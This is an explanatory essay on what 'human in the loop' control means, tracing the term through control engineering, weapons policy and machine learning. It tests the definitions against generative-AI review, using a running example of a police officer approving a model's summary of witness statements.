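# What human-in-the-loop control means and whether it applies to open-ended generative AI

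## Where the phrase comes from and what is different about generative AI

"Human in the loop" describes an arrangement in which a person takes part in the working of an automated system. Lawmakers, companies and safety researchers use the phrase mostly to reassure people that somebody will catch the machine's mistakes, but they seldom mean the same arrangement. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that it covers both an annotator who repeatedly supplies labels at a learning program's request and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. A typical definition requires only that human input remain in the process "at some level", a requirement that *Humanwashing* (2026) dismisses as too vague to mean anything in practice.

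In a stricter sense, a human is in the loop when a process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop when the process would produce its output anyway, but the person can stop or change it. Control is the power to bring a system's outcomes within a desired range and keep them there, so a person can be in the loop and still have very little control.

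The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces current usage to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the person in the loop has a different job in each.

### The operator, the authoriser and the annotator

The loop was originally a control loop. In a household thermostat, a sensor measures the temperature of a room, a switch compares it with the setting, the heater comes on if the room is too cold, and the sensor measures again. During the Second World War, engineers had to deal with machines whose control loop included a person. A gunner in a powered turret sees how far the gun points from the target, moves a handle, and looks again. The gunner was a component of the system, and the gun could not track a target without one. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*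 (Sheridan, 2020), a history of the field from 1940 to 1985, credits Tustin in Britain (1944) and James, Nichols and Phillips in the United States (1947) with the first models to describe a human operator with the kind of equations that engineers used for machines. Later versions predicted an operator's responses with 95% accuracy, at least on well-defined tasks.

Computers then took over the component's work, and the person began supervising the computer. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called this supervisory control. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) quotes a definition in which one or more operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer", and the computer itself closes the control loop through motors, valves or other effectors that act on the process. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control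 Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, explains the name by analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The report applies the idea to aircraft, ships, power stations, chemical plants and robots. It also allows a looser version, in which the computer only condenses data for display or expands the operator's commands into detailed actions, without acting on feedback of its own.

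The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. Because the doors would have closed without the operator, the operator is strictly "on the loop" rather than in it, as is a pilot who watches an autopilot. The oldest tradition behind the phrase "human in the loop" is largely about people whom engineers had already taken out of the inner loop.

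In the debate over weapons, the person in the loop authorises force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons by the human's role. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts with no human input. The report also counts a human-on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to make a difference. It cites a US Army lawyer, a proponent of such weapons, who wrote that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

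Official doctrine mostly avoids the phrase. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the term "semi-autonomous weapon system" where the group would say "human in the loop". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), that standard still lacked a clear definition in 2026. A defence bill that a Senate committee drafted in June 2026 would add concrete requirements, including a method of intervention or termination, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how the system selected its targets.

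One reason for the official caution may be that the phrase doesn't specify which loop it refers to. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card for British defence projects, illustrates this with an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. A human is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but not if it is the final guidance. Anyone who claims that a human is in the loop should therefore specify which process they mean.

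Machine learning researchers use the phrase in a sense that has little to do with supervision. According to *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024), the human is typically either a source of expert knowledge or a labelling "oracle". The term "oracle" comes from active learning, in which a program trains on a few labelled examples, picks out the unlabelled ones it would learn most from, and has a person label them. Theorists treat the person's labels as the truth, but *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) notes that in practice the designers of such systems have to allow for some wrong labels. Rahwan extends the idea to anyone who marks an email as spam.

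The annotator's labels change how the model treats later cases, and in active learning the program chooses which cases the annotator sees. Training depends on the annotator, but once the finished model is in use, the annotator has no control over any particular output. Having "humans in the loop" during training therefore does not imply that a human will check the model's outputs in use.

### Generative models, prompts and agents

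Pilots, weapons operators and annotators mostly dealt with outputs they could read off a dial or name in a word. Much of the AI that followed produced similar outputs, such as a category, a match or a risk score.

A generative model is a program that produces new text, code, images or sound resembling the material it learned from. Bianchini (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, observes that engineers and the public use the term differently, and that the public has come to define it more by the character of the output than by the technique behind it. The public's emphasis on output is probably more useful for questions about human review.

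Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, take a passage of text and compute a probability for each word or fragment of a word that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the procedure until it has written a sentence or a page. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce two different pages. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of policing, stress that developers do not train these models for any particular task. Developers train them on billions of documents to capture the statistical structure of language, and the ability to summarise, translate or write code results from that training. Developers commonly add a round of training on human feedback, so annotators play a role here too.

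A prompt is the question, instruction, set of documents, or mixture of these that a person gives the model to work from. It replaces a good deal of engineering. To build a tool that predicts reoffending, somebody has to define the task, gather labelled cases and measure the errors. Relins and Birks write that a new application of a general-purpose model requires only a prompt. Bianchini adds that the user hardly needs to know how the system works inside. The user does need skill to word the prompt well and then to judge whether the result is reliable, and human review happens at this second step.

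An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system, without a person specifying each step. A basic chatbot returns one output for each query, but an agent may search, write files, run programs and send messages before it returns anything. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent takes these intermediate actions faster than its user can meaningfully review them. They also observe that the user's role combines all three lineages, since the user is supposed to prevent unintended harm, as a pilot does, and authorise consequential actions, as a weapons operator does, while the user's exchanges with the agent may be used to train later models. Mitchell and colleagues call all of this "human in the loop", which is much broader than the strict sense.

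### What makes an output open-ended

Mitchell and colleagues describe long-form text and code as open-ended and say there is often "no single correct answer to check against". The description is fair, but writers who use the word "open-ended" tend to treat three properties as one, and each causes different problems for a reviewer, a person who checks a particular output before anyone uses it.

Let *X* be the set of all outputs that a system could produce in response to a request. Let *A*, the acceptable set, contain every member of *X* that would meet the purpose, whether or not anyone can list or describe them beforehand. A specification is a statement, made before the output exists, of what would count as acceptable, and it is complete if it picks out exactly the members of *A*. An output is open-ended in the full sense when:

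- *X* is very large;
- *A* has many members;
- nobody has a complete specification in advance.

Without a test for completeness, "a good summary" would count as a complete specification of good summaries. A workable test is to imagine two people who both understand the specification but disagree about whether some output meets it. The specification settles that case if and only if their disagreement proves that at least one of them has made a mistake.

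| Output | Very large space? | Many acceptable answers? | Complete specification in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess move | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| A formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A translation | Yes | Yes | In part |
| A eulogy | Yes | Yes | No |

As the chess entry shows, a specification can be complete and still be very hard to apply. A typical position allows only a few dozen legal moves, and the rules determine which are good, meaning those that keep the best result the position allows against perfect play. In most positions nobody can work out which moves those are. Even so, if one grandmaster says a move throws away the win and another disagrees, one of them is wrong.

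A formal proof is an argument written in a language so exact that a program can check every line. A provable theorem has infinitely many proofs, and the program accepts all of them. In this case, neither the unlimited number of possible outputs nor the many acceptable answers prevents checking.

A specification only partly settles what makes a translation good. The source text rules out a great deal, so a translator who drops a "not" has made an error. But two good translators can disagree about whether a letter should sound stiff or merely polite without either being wrong. A leaflet on drug dosage leaves less room for such choices than a poem does, and writing a eulogy leaves the most. The family can say beforehand that the names and dates must be right, and perhaps that nobody should mention a lawsuit, but they will judge the rest when they hear it.

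Other tasks also have some of these properties without the others. Multiplying two fifty-digit numbers has an astronomical number of possible answers, only one of which is right. Choosing between two finalists for a poetry prize has just two possible outputs and no complete specification. A large space of possible outputs is therefore a small problem by itself. A text of 200 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 is one of 10^800 possible sequences, but nearly all of them are gibberish that any reader would reject at once. Having many acceptable answers is an inconvenience, because the reviewer can no longer judge an output just by comparing it with a reference answer. The serious difficulty is the missing specification, because it leaves the reviewer to decide what counts as acceptable while looking at a candidate output.

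Code can meet a partial specification and still be unacceptable. Programmers write unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a piece of code does what it should in chosen cases. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 experiment by Rein on tasks selected because tests could measure success. Code written by general-purpose models often passed the tests but was still unfit for use.

The difficulty of specifying the criteria for control predates generative AI. Sheridan and Hennessy thought human supervisors better than computers at handling non-routine situations in most complex plants, in part because engineers could not quantify those criteria. In the later history, Sheridan went further and described the human's function as supplying "the goals, the norms, the criteria of goodness", while conceding that it is difficult or impossible to get a supervisor to say exactly what these are. Chemical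 plant operators still knew the permissible range for a temperature or a pressure and could treat a departure from it as a fault. A page of prose has few such ranges, and staying within them does little to guarantee that the page is good.

Relins and Birks would instead have rules distinguish narrow from general-purpose AI by the underlying model, however specialised the product built on it looks. That makes sense for deciding how much testing a system needs before deployment, because the model's weaknesses carry over to the product. For a reviewer, the output matters more. A language model used to sort letters into complaints and other correspondence returns one of two labels for each letter, but the same model produces open-ended text when used to write replies to the complaints.

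### A credit score and a summary of witness statements

A bank might use a model trained on past loans to give each applicant a score that estimates their chance of default. A loan officer looks at the score and the applicant's file, then decides whether to lend. The score can take a few hundred possible values. The bank defined what makes a score correct when it chose what the model should predict, such as a missed payment within two years. One default does not show that a low-risk score was wrong, but the scores can be right or wrong as a group. If they are right, about five in a hundred applicants given a 5% chance of default will default. Relins and Birks make the general point that the builders of such a system can calculate its error rates because they had to define the task before they could train the model.

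The loan officer can add information the model lacks. In one of Rahwan's examples, someone mistypes an applicant's age, the system rejects an adult as ineligible for credit, and a human spots the error from the applicant's photograph. The officer can catch this without redoing the calculation. Not everything about the loan is completely specified, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the bank should lend to this applicant or use such scores at all. But the bank fixed beforehand what counts as a correct score.

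A police officer with six witness statements about a fight outside a pub might give them to a language model and ask for a one-page summary. The officer reads the summary, perhaps changes a line, and puts it on the file. A supervisor who has not read the statements may later rely on that summary when deciding what to do next.

Some errors in a summary of six witness statements can be specified in advance, such as mentioning a seventh witness or putting the red jacket on the wrong man. But suppose four witnesses say the man in the red jacket swung first, and two say somebody had pushed him. One summary gives the push its own sentence, another puts it in a subordinate clause, and a third leaves it out as a minor discrepancy, yet every sentence in all three may be true. Relins and Birks describe how a summary can omit or over-emphasise evidence so that the whole misleads although no single element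 is false. Wording can also mislead, as when a model calls one person "aggressive" and another, who behaved in the same way, "distressed". Two experienced officers could disagree about which summary is acceptable even if both had read the statements correctly.

The loan officer and the police officer are both in the loop in the strict sense, because the bank makes no loan until the loan officer decides and the summary does not enter the file until the police officer approves it. But the loan officer works with a score whose standard of correctness already existed, while the police officer has to supply much of the standard while reading. To be useful in the police officer's case, a definition of human control would at least have to distinguish an officer who can keep the summary within the range the investigation needs from one who merely signs it.

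## In the loop or on the loop: the difference a person's contribution makes

Baum and Laux think the picture of a person "in" or "on" a loop obscures more than it clarifies, so they define both terms by what the person's contribution causes. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective output without them. In this strict sense, the police officer who must approve a summary before it goes on the file is in the loop, and so is a colleague who approves every summary unread. A person is on the loop if the process effectively produces an output whenever nobody outside it intervenes, but they could still prevent, change or override that output, or change the process itself.

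The word "effectively" means that an output counts only once it takes effect, so a draft waiting in a queue doesn't count yet. An output can be a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or a piece of content, so the definitions cover generated text. Both definitions concern a system in use, so they don't cover the annotator who labelled its training data.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. A quick way to tell which role someone has is to imagine that they do nothing. They are in the loop if the process would then stop, and at most on the loop if it would continue.

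The difference is easy to miss on the best-known scale of automation, where it is only one of the nine steps between ten levels. Sheridan and Verplank devised the scale in 1978 for remotely operated work under the sea, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives the full wording. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux's distinction falls between levels 5 and 6, because the computer needs the human's approval to act at level 5 but acts at level 6 unless the human vetoes it in time.

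Suppose a police force's software drafts summaries of witness statements. At level 5, it holds each draft until an officer approves it. At level 6, it files each draft after an hour unless the officer objects. Both levels can produce identical files as long as the officer reads every draft promptly. But if the officer is off sick, drafts pile up at level 5 and are filed unread at level 6.

A mandatory sign-off is a gate even if the person signing always says yes, because the output can't take effect without the signature. A signature that comes after the output has taken effect is not a gate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point about agents that ask for approval after doing something irreversible, which notifies the person but gives them no control. Likewise, the police officer's approval would not be a gate if the supervisor could open drafts on a shared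 system and act on them before the officer approved them.

Suppose someone monitors an automated process all night and sees no reason to step in. The outputs are exactly what they would have been if nobody had been watching. Baum and Laux still don't regard the monitoring as idle, because the person would have intervened if an output had been defective. But when nothing goes wrong, it is impossible to tell from the outputs alone whether the person was attentive or asleep. An attentive watcher and a sleeping one may both count as on the loop, since the definition requires only that an intervention be possible. Baum and Laux treat being prepared and able to intervene well as a further requirement, which belongs to oversight.

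If the watcher steps in and changes an output, that output could not have existed without them. A gate is necessary for every output of the process, while a switch is necessary only for the outputs that the person changes.

Baum and Laux also describe a car whose driver is in the loop for some functions but not others. The car asks the driver to confirm every lane change, which puts the driver in the loop. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. In an emergency it brakes by itself, too fast for the driver to be in or on the loop at that moment, although a driver who can adjust the braking's sensitivity beforehand has what Baum and Laux call an anticipatory role.

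The definitions need adjusting for some cases. An agent that buys office supplies might ask the manager for approval only when an order exceeds £100. Under a literal reading of the definitions, the manager is neither in nor on the loop of buying supplies, because some purchases need no approval and others cannot happen without it. Treating large and small orders as separate processes solves this. A similar problem arises if either of two sergeants can approve a summary, since neither is individually necessary. Here it is better to say that the role is in the loop, whoever fills it.

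Baum and Laux's classification of batch review is also debatable. They class decisions "released only after batch review" with real-time supervision, which makes the reviewer a switch. That is right if the batch goes out on schedule whether or not anybody has looked at it, but if it can't go out until the reviewer has looked at it, the reviewer is a gate.

### Other places to draw the line

A scale of degree shows differences that the division into gates and switches leaves out. At level 2 of the ten-level scale the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. The human is a gate at all three levels, but somebody choosing among three drafts usually has more say than somebody who sees one. Level 2 is impossible for open-ended output, because no system can list every acceptable summary of a pub fight. The upper levels differ mainly in what the human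 finds out after the computer has acted, which matters to anyone hoping to correct it later.

Shneiderman has a more basic objection to the scale. A single line from human control to computer automation makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. Yet people who use lifts and cameras appreciate the automation and still think they are operating the device. Shneiderman would plot automation and human control on separate axes. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, a piano is the reverse, and a mousetrap is low on both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) adopts the same separation. It seems right, but it still needs a definition of "high" control, and a gate and a switch could get the same control rating.

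*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its running example is a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. An agent that treats the user as a consultant may ask what the report should look like. One that treats the user as an approver picks a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks the user to approve it. If both agents wait for a reply, neither can proceed without the user, but the user contributes much more in the first case. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but is still on the loop.

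Requiring approval may also do little to reduce risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn revenue on its own with one that first needs a simple approval from its user, and judge their risks to be similar. The second agent can't proceed without its user, but the approval is very easy to give.

Definitions by position cause the most confusion, because writers use the same prepositions for different arrangements. In *Preposition Salad*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) set out to sort humans and AI "in", "on", "over", "along" and "under" the loop. In 2019, a European Commission expert group defined "human-in-the-loop" as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. That definition includes a person who can intervene in every cycle but doesn't have to, so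 what the expert group calls "in the loop" can be what Baum and Laux call "on the loop".

Engineers sometimes use "in" and "on" the loop as Baum and Laux do. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), a human-in-the-loop system takes no action without human approval. The paper recommends this for discrete actions with long intervals between decisions, such as planning a trajectory, and puts the human on the loop where people may be too slow to approve every action. A person's position in or on the loop indicates roughly how close they are to individual decisions, but not what happens if they stay silent.

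*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* classifies systems by who leads. The human is in the loop when the AI makes the decision and people supply corrections, as when a video recommender takes account of users' feedback. The AI is in the loop when a human makes the decision and the AI assists, as when a physician is about to prescribe steroids to a diabetic patient and an AI system suggests reconsidering. Baum and Laux's definitions nearly reverse these labels. The recommender shows its videos whether or not anybody objects, so the person correcting it is on the loop. The physician is in the loop because there is no prescription without them.

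A person can be necessary to a system and still follow the machine in everything, so it matters who leads. This is hard to determine for generative AI. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* classes the large general-purpose models as AI-led, with users giving the text a thumbs up or down. Yet its description of human-led systems includes an AI that gives a person a summary of information from several sources. The police officer's language model fits both descriptions, since the model leads in writing the summary and the officer leads in investigating the fight. The paper allows for this by treating the two arrangements as nested, so a system that is human-led overall can be AI-led in a narrow task.

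Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, would rather give up the loop vocabulary for ethical purposes. They object that it measures people by how dispensable they are, and that it wavers between the human as a component of the machine and the human as its overseer. Baum and Laux's gate and switch keep those two roles apart, but Anderson and Fort want to rate something else, namely a person's part in the community that produces the technology. Their scale gives one to three points for each of three things:

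- inclusion, from being replaceable by anybody to having the technology built around one's own skills;
- guidance, from having one's use of the system passively registered to designing complex parts of it;
- persistence, from a brief contribution to one that carries over into other projects.

A safety driver in a self-driving car, who can press a red button to stop it, scores one for inclusion, one for guidance and two or three for persistence. The developers of a machine learning system can score three on each. Anderson and Fort conclude that the safety driver is not "really" in command, which captures how little the driver shaped the way the car behaves. But if the car is heading towards a pedestrian, the driver, unlike the developers, can stop it. Baum and Laux's distinction is more useful for deciding whether anybody can keep a bad output from taking effect.

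### The person who types the prompt

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a poem about the sea. If the process runs from typing the prompt to receiving the poem, the user is in the loop in the same sense as the loan officer, because there would be no poem without the prompt. But the user chose only the subject, while the model supplied the metre, the images and the ending.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, offer a way to put a number on such cases. They start from how improbable a text *y* is for a language model, first without the user's prompt *x* and then with it:

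human contribution = [*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y* | *x*)] / *I*(*y*)

Here *I*(*y*) is the negative logarithm of the text's probability without the prompt, and *I*(*y* | *x*) is the same quantity given the prompt. If a text carries 100 bits of information without the prompt and 84 bits given the prompt, the prompt accounts for 16 bits, or 16%. In real users' conversations with ChatGPT, Xie and colleagues report 16.14% for a creative-writing case and 92.86% for an editing case, although the user was equally necessary in both.

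The measure matches people's intuitions fairly well. Human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of cases and agreed with its ranking about 96% of the time, although Xie and colleagues had excluded pairs with nearly equal scores. They warn against equating the score with creativity or authorship. It doesn't measure control either. An officer who pastes six witness statements into a prompt might well get a high score without having written any of them or formed a view about the fight.

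It also doesn't help much to say that the user was necessary for this exact poem. A slightly different prompt would probably have produced a different poem, but the user can hardly predict how the wording would change. The user has the same sort of influence over the wording as somebody shaking a dice cup has over the numbers.

Another difficulty is that causal necessity alone gives no reason to count the user who prompts a chatbot as in the loop but not a person who applies for a loan. The bank decides nothing until somebody applies, yet nobody would call the applicant the human in the loop. The applicant could be excluded by treating the application as an input and starting the process when the bank receives it, which fits Baum and Laux's picture of a causal chain running from input to output. But a prompt is also an input, so the same reasoning would exclude the user, who would then be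 on the loop only if there were some way to stop or change the answer.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors in a statistics course for three months while they reviewed a chat-based learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors read the logs afterwards and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. Faas and colleagues classify them as on the loop, with a delay, because a student had already received an answer by the time a tutor saw it. The lecturer used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. Because every answer required a student's question, the university could truthfully have said that the system had a human in the loop, but that human would have been the student, whom the tutors were supposed to protect.

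### Writing the summary, or writing and filing it

The police officer's position likewise depends on where the process begins and ends, and on what the software does by default.

| Process | Arrangement | Officer's position |
|---|---|---|
| From typing the prompt to a draft | The officer writes the prompt | In the loop |
| From receiving the prompt to a draft | The officer can press "stop" | On the loop |
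| From the statements to a draft | The software starts by itself and the officer cannot interrupt it | Neither |
| From the statements to the file | The software waits for the officer's approval | In the loop |
| From the statements to the file | The software files the draft after an hour unless the officer objects | On the loop |

None of these ways of dividing up the work is wrong, but a police force that wants to reassure the public can pick the one that sounds best. If the worry is that a misleading summary will influence an investigation, the relevant process continues until the summary enters the file, because that is when it starts to have consequences. An officer who only types the prompt does nothing to stop a misleading summary from getting that far.

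An officer who is a gate for the whole summary may be only a switch for its contents. The model's draft determines how prominently to mention the push that only two of the six witnesses reported, the order of events, and the choice between "aggressive" and "distressed". If the officer approves the summary, each of these choices goes on the file unless the officer changes it. A one-page summary contains dozens of such choices, and the officer can approve them all with a single click.

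If a person's action is causally necessary for an output to take effect, the person can block the output, and it won't take effect merely because they were ill or overworked. That is valuable when a bad output would do more harm than a missing one. But the person may not have read or understood the output, and may have had no way to obtain a better one. An officer who can only accept or reject may turn down ten drafts and still have no acceptable summary. A person can also influence the content without being causally necessary. An officer with an hour to rewrite a summary before the software files it is only on the loop, but may shape the text far more than a colleague who has to approve it and cannot edit it.

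### Where the reviewer's judgement comes from

Baum and Laux add a second dimension because two people in the same causal position can reach their judgements in different ways. They call a person and a system "complementary" if each forms its judgement separately, and "hybrid" if the person's judgement partly depends on how the system represents the case. Their test is whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. They regard this as a matter of degree.

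Both gates and switches can judge independently or depend on the system for their judgement. A judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside the law and the facts of the case is a gate who judges independently. A surgeon who can see certain tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display is a gate whose judgement depends on the system. An operator who watches warehouse robots through cameras is a switch and can judge independently. A clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care is also a switch, but after long use may have learned from the system what a dangerous patient looks like, and may rely on that even when overriding an alert.

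Suppose the supervisor has to approve the summary of the pub fight and knows the case only from that summary. Baum and Laux's description and their test then seem to give different answers. The supervisor's judgement sounds hybrid, because everything the supervisor believes about the fight depends on the model's account. But it passes the test for complementary judgement, because the supervisor could in principle have formed the same beliefs by reading the six statements. The test works well for the surgeon, who has no other way of seeing the tissue. But a reviewer of generated text can often get the facts from another source, and what matters is whether the reviewer did so.

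A more useful question about a reviewer is whether their judgement would have been different if the output had been wrong. If the model left out the push, an officer who has read the statements might notice. The supervisor could not, because the summary agrees with everything the supervisor knows. The supervisor can still catch an impossible time or a contradiction, since those errors are visible on the page, but only somebody who knows what the summary should have contained can spot an omission.

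Some cases fall in between. An officer might read the summary before the statements, and so already think of one man as "aggressive" when reading them. That officer has independent access to the facts but perhaps not a fully independent view of them. The statistics tutors were better placed because they had the expertise to teach the course, so they could work through an exercise themselves and spot a wrong formula in the log.

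Faas and colleagues, following Baum and Laux, hold that effective assessment requires judgement at least partly independent of the system under review. To assess the summary effectively, somebody has to go back to the statements. A second supervisor who also read only the summary would add another approval step but would be no more likely to find the missing push.

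## How much of the output a person can determine: formal models

An officer who has read the six witness statements can judge a model's summary of them without relying on the model. If the summary is bad, the officer's options depend on which replies the software accepts. With only "approve" and "reject" buttons, the officer cannot say that the push deserves its own sentence. Researchers have tried to measure how much of an output a person can determine, using ideas from the theory of computation, information theory and control engineering.

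### A program that consults a person

The most explicit model comes from *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It uses an oracle machine, an ordinary program that can also get answers from outside. At certain points the program writes a question on a special tape, something outside the program replaces the question with an answer, and the program continues. Theorists use oracles to work out what a program could compute with help on a problem it can't solve by itself. In this model the oracle is a person who answers while the system is in use, unlike the "oracle" in active learning, which provides labels for training.

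Despite the name, the person need not be wise and may be tired, mistaken or inconsistent. Different people may also answer on different days. Chiodo and colleagues assume only that the developer can't predict the answers, since a developer who could would program them in. The developer still decides when the person gets a question and what happens to the answer.

Different answers can send the program down different paths, so the possible runs form a tree. A query is real if the tree forks at that point and the branches don't all lead to the same set of possible outputs. If a route planner asks the driver to pick a colour for the menu and then gives the same directions whatever the driver picks, the query isn't real. The person can also halt the program at any query, but "no output" doesn't count as one of the possible outputs.

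Chiodo and colleagues use real queries to define three set-ups:

- In trivial monitoring, the program consults the person, but none of the queries is real.
- In an endpoint action, the program makes exactly one real query and then stops, with the person's answer as its output.
- In an involved interaction, the program makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance.

A route planner can work in any of these ways. It may present one route, which the driver can take or ignore (trivial monitoring). It may present several, labelled "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and let the driver choose (endpoint action). Or the driver may say "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner may ask when, what the driver needs to bring and who else is coming, with each answer affecting the next question (involved interaction). The planner could end up suggesting the train, or a day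 closer to the sibling's birthday.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because a program that can consult the same person repeatedly can solve more problems than one that must hand over to them at the end. They also argue that repeated consultation makes the program easier to understand. Each question has to make sense to a human, so it reveals something about what the program is doing, and the questions divide one large black box into a chain of smaller ones.

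The number of questions can be misleading, however. Suppose the planner always asks the same 20 yes/no questions. In principle, it could instead work out a route for every combination of answers and let the driver pick from the list, which would replace the 20 questions with a single choice. There is little mathematical difference between the two designs, but the list would have 2^20 (1,048,576) entries, too many for a driver to use.

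Whether a query is real also depends on the rest of the program. In another of the paper's examples, a program tries to guess a whole number that is the sum of two unknown numbers. It asks whether the first is even, then whether the second is. The first answer rules out nothing, because the sum could still be anything while the second number is unknown. The second answer settles whether the sum is even, so the second query is real, but that answer would have ruled out nothing without the first.

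This makes the definition awkward to apply to chatbots. Chiodo and colleagues' example of involved interaction is creative work with a language model, in which a user prompts, reads the result and prompts again. But if the user can always type "forget all that and start again", an early prompt need not rule out any final text, so it doesn't count as real under the definition. The example counts as involved only if we assume that earlier exchanges restrict what later ones can produce, as they do in practice when a user builds on a draft.

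A real query doesn't guarantee that the person gets what they want either. Chiodo and colleagues consider a machine that does the opposite of what the person answers. Its queries are real, since a different answer would have produced a different output. The definition tests for influence, and a person can have a lot of influence over a machine without being able to make it do anything useful.

The terms also conflict with the causal definition, under which a person is in the loop if no output can take effect without them. An officer who must approve each summary but can't edit it meets that definition. Under Chiodo and colleagues' definitions, the same officer is doing trivial monitoring, a kind of human-on-the-loop arrangement, because any summary that reaches the file is exactly what the model wrote. The classifications differ because the causal definition concerns whether an output takes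 effect and the oracle model concerns its content. Chiodo and colleagues use "trivial" to describe the officer's contribution to the content, and they accept that the power to stop a process can be crucial to safety.

### Counting bits

A simpler measure, which applies to any kind of reply, is how much information the reply carries. A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits. Approving or rejecting a draft therefore carries at most 1 bit, choosing among four drafts carries at most 2, and answering 20 yes/no questions carries at most 20.

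These are upper limits, because a predictable reply carries less information. An officer who approves 95% of summaries supplies about 0.29 bits per decision on average, and one who approves 99% supplies about 0.08. A low figure doesn't prove that the officer is careless, since nearly all the summaries may be good.

Xie and colleagues measure the information in a text by how improbable the text is. If each word is about as hard to predict as a choice among 64 equally likely words, it carries 6 bits, and a 500-word text carries 3,000. The exact figure depends on the model and the text, but it will usually be far more than anybody can supply by pressing buttons.

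A prompt can supply much more information than a button press, but a short prompt still leaves most of the text open. Xie and colleagues had models produce news articles from four kinds of input: a complete article averaging 533 words, a summary of about 78, a headline of about nine, and a subject of about four. Their measure of the human share tended to fall as the input got shorter. A prompt can't account for more information than it contains. If each word of a four-word subject were chosen from 4,096 equally likely words, the subject would contain 48 bits, less than 2% of the 3,000 bits in a 500-word article.

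The reviewer needs information too. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* proves that for each bit a controller learns about a system before acting, it can reduce the uncertainty about the system's state by at most one bit more than the best reduction possible without observing. By the same reasoning, an officer who glances at a summary only to check whether it names the right people can't make much use of a sophisticated editing tool.

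### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The best-known limit of this kind is much older. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby describes regulation as a game between a source of disturbances, *D*, and a regulator, *R*. *D* picks a row of a table. *R* sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Here is a smaller table than most of Ashby's:

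| *D*'s move | *R* plays left | *R* plays right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |

*R* can get outcome a by playing left against move 1 and right against move 2, but it cannot get a against 3 or 4. No matter how *R* responds to the four moves, at least two different outcomes will occur.

Ashby's law generalises this result. It assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so *R* can't get the same outcome against two different moves by making the same reply. To keep getting one outcome, *R* has to switch to a new column for every new row, and it eventually runs out of columns. With *r* rows and *c* columns, there must be at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. If *V* stands for variety, measured in bits, then

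*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses).

In the table, *D* has 2 bits of variety and *R* has 1, so at least 1 bit remains in the outcomes. Ashby's everyday example is a press photographer photographing 20 subjects that differ in distance and lighting. To get uniformly good negatives, the photographer needs a camera with at least 20 settings.

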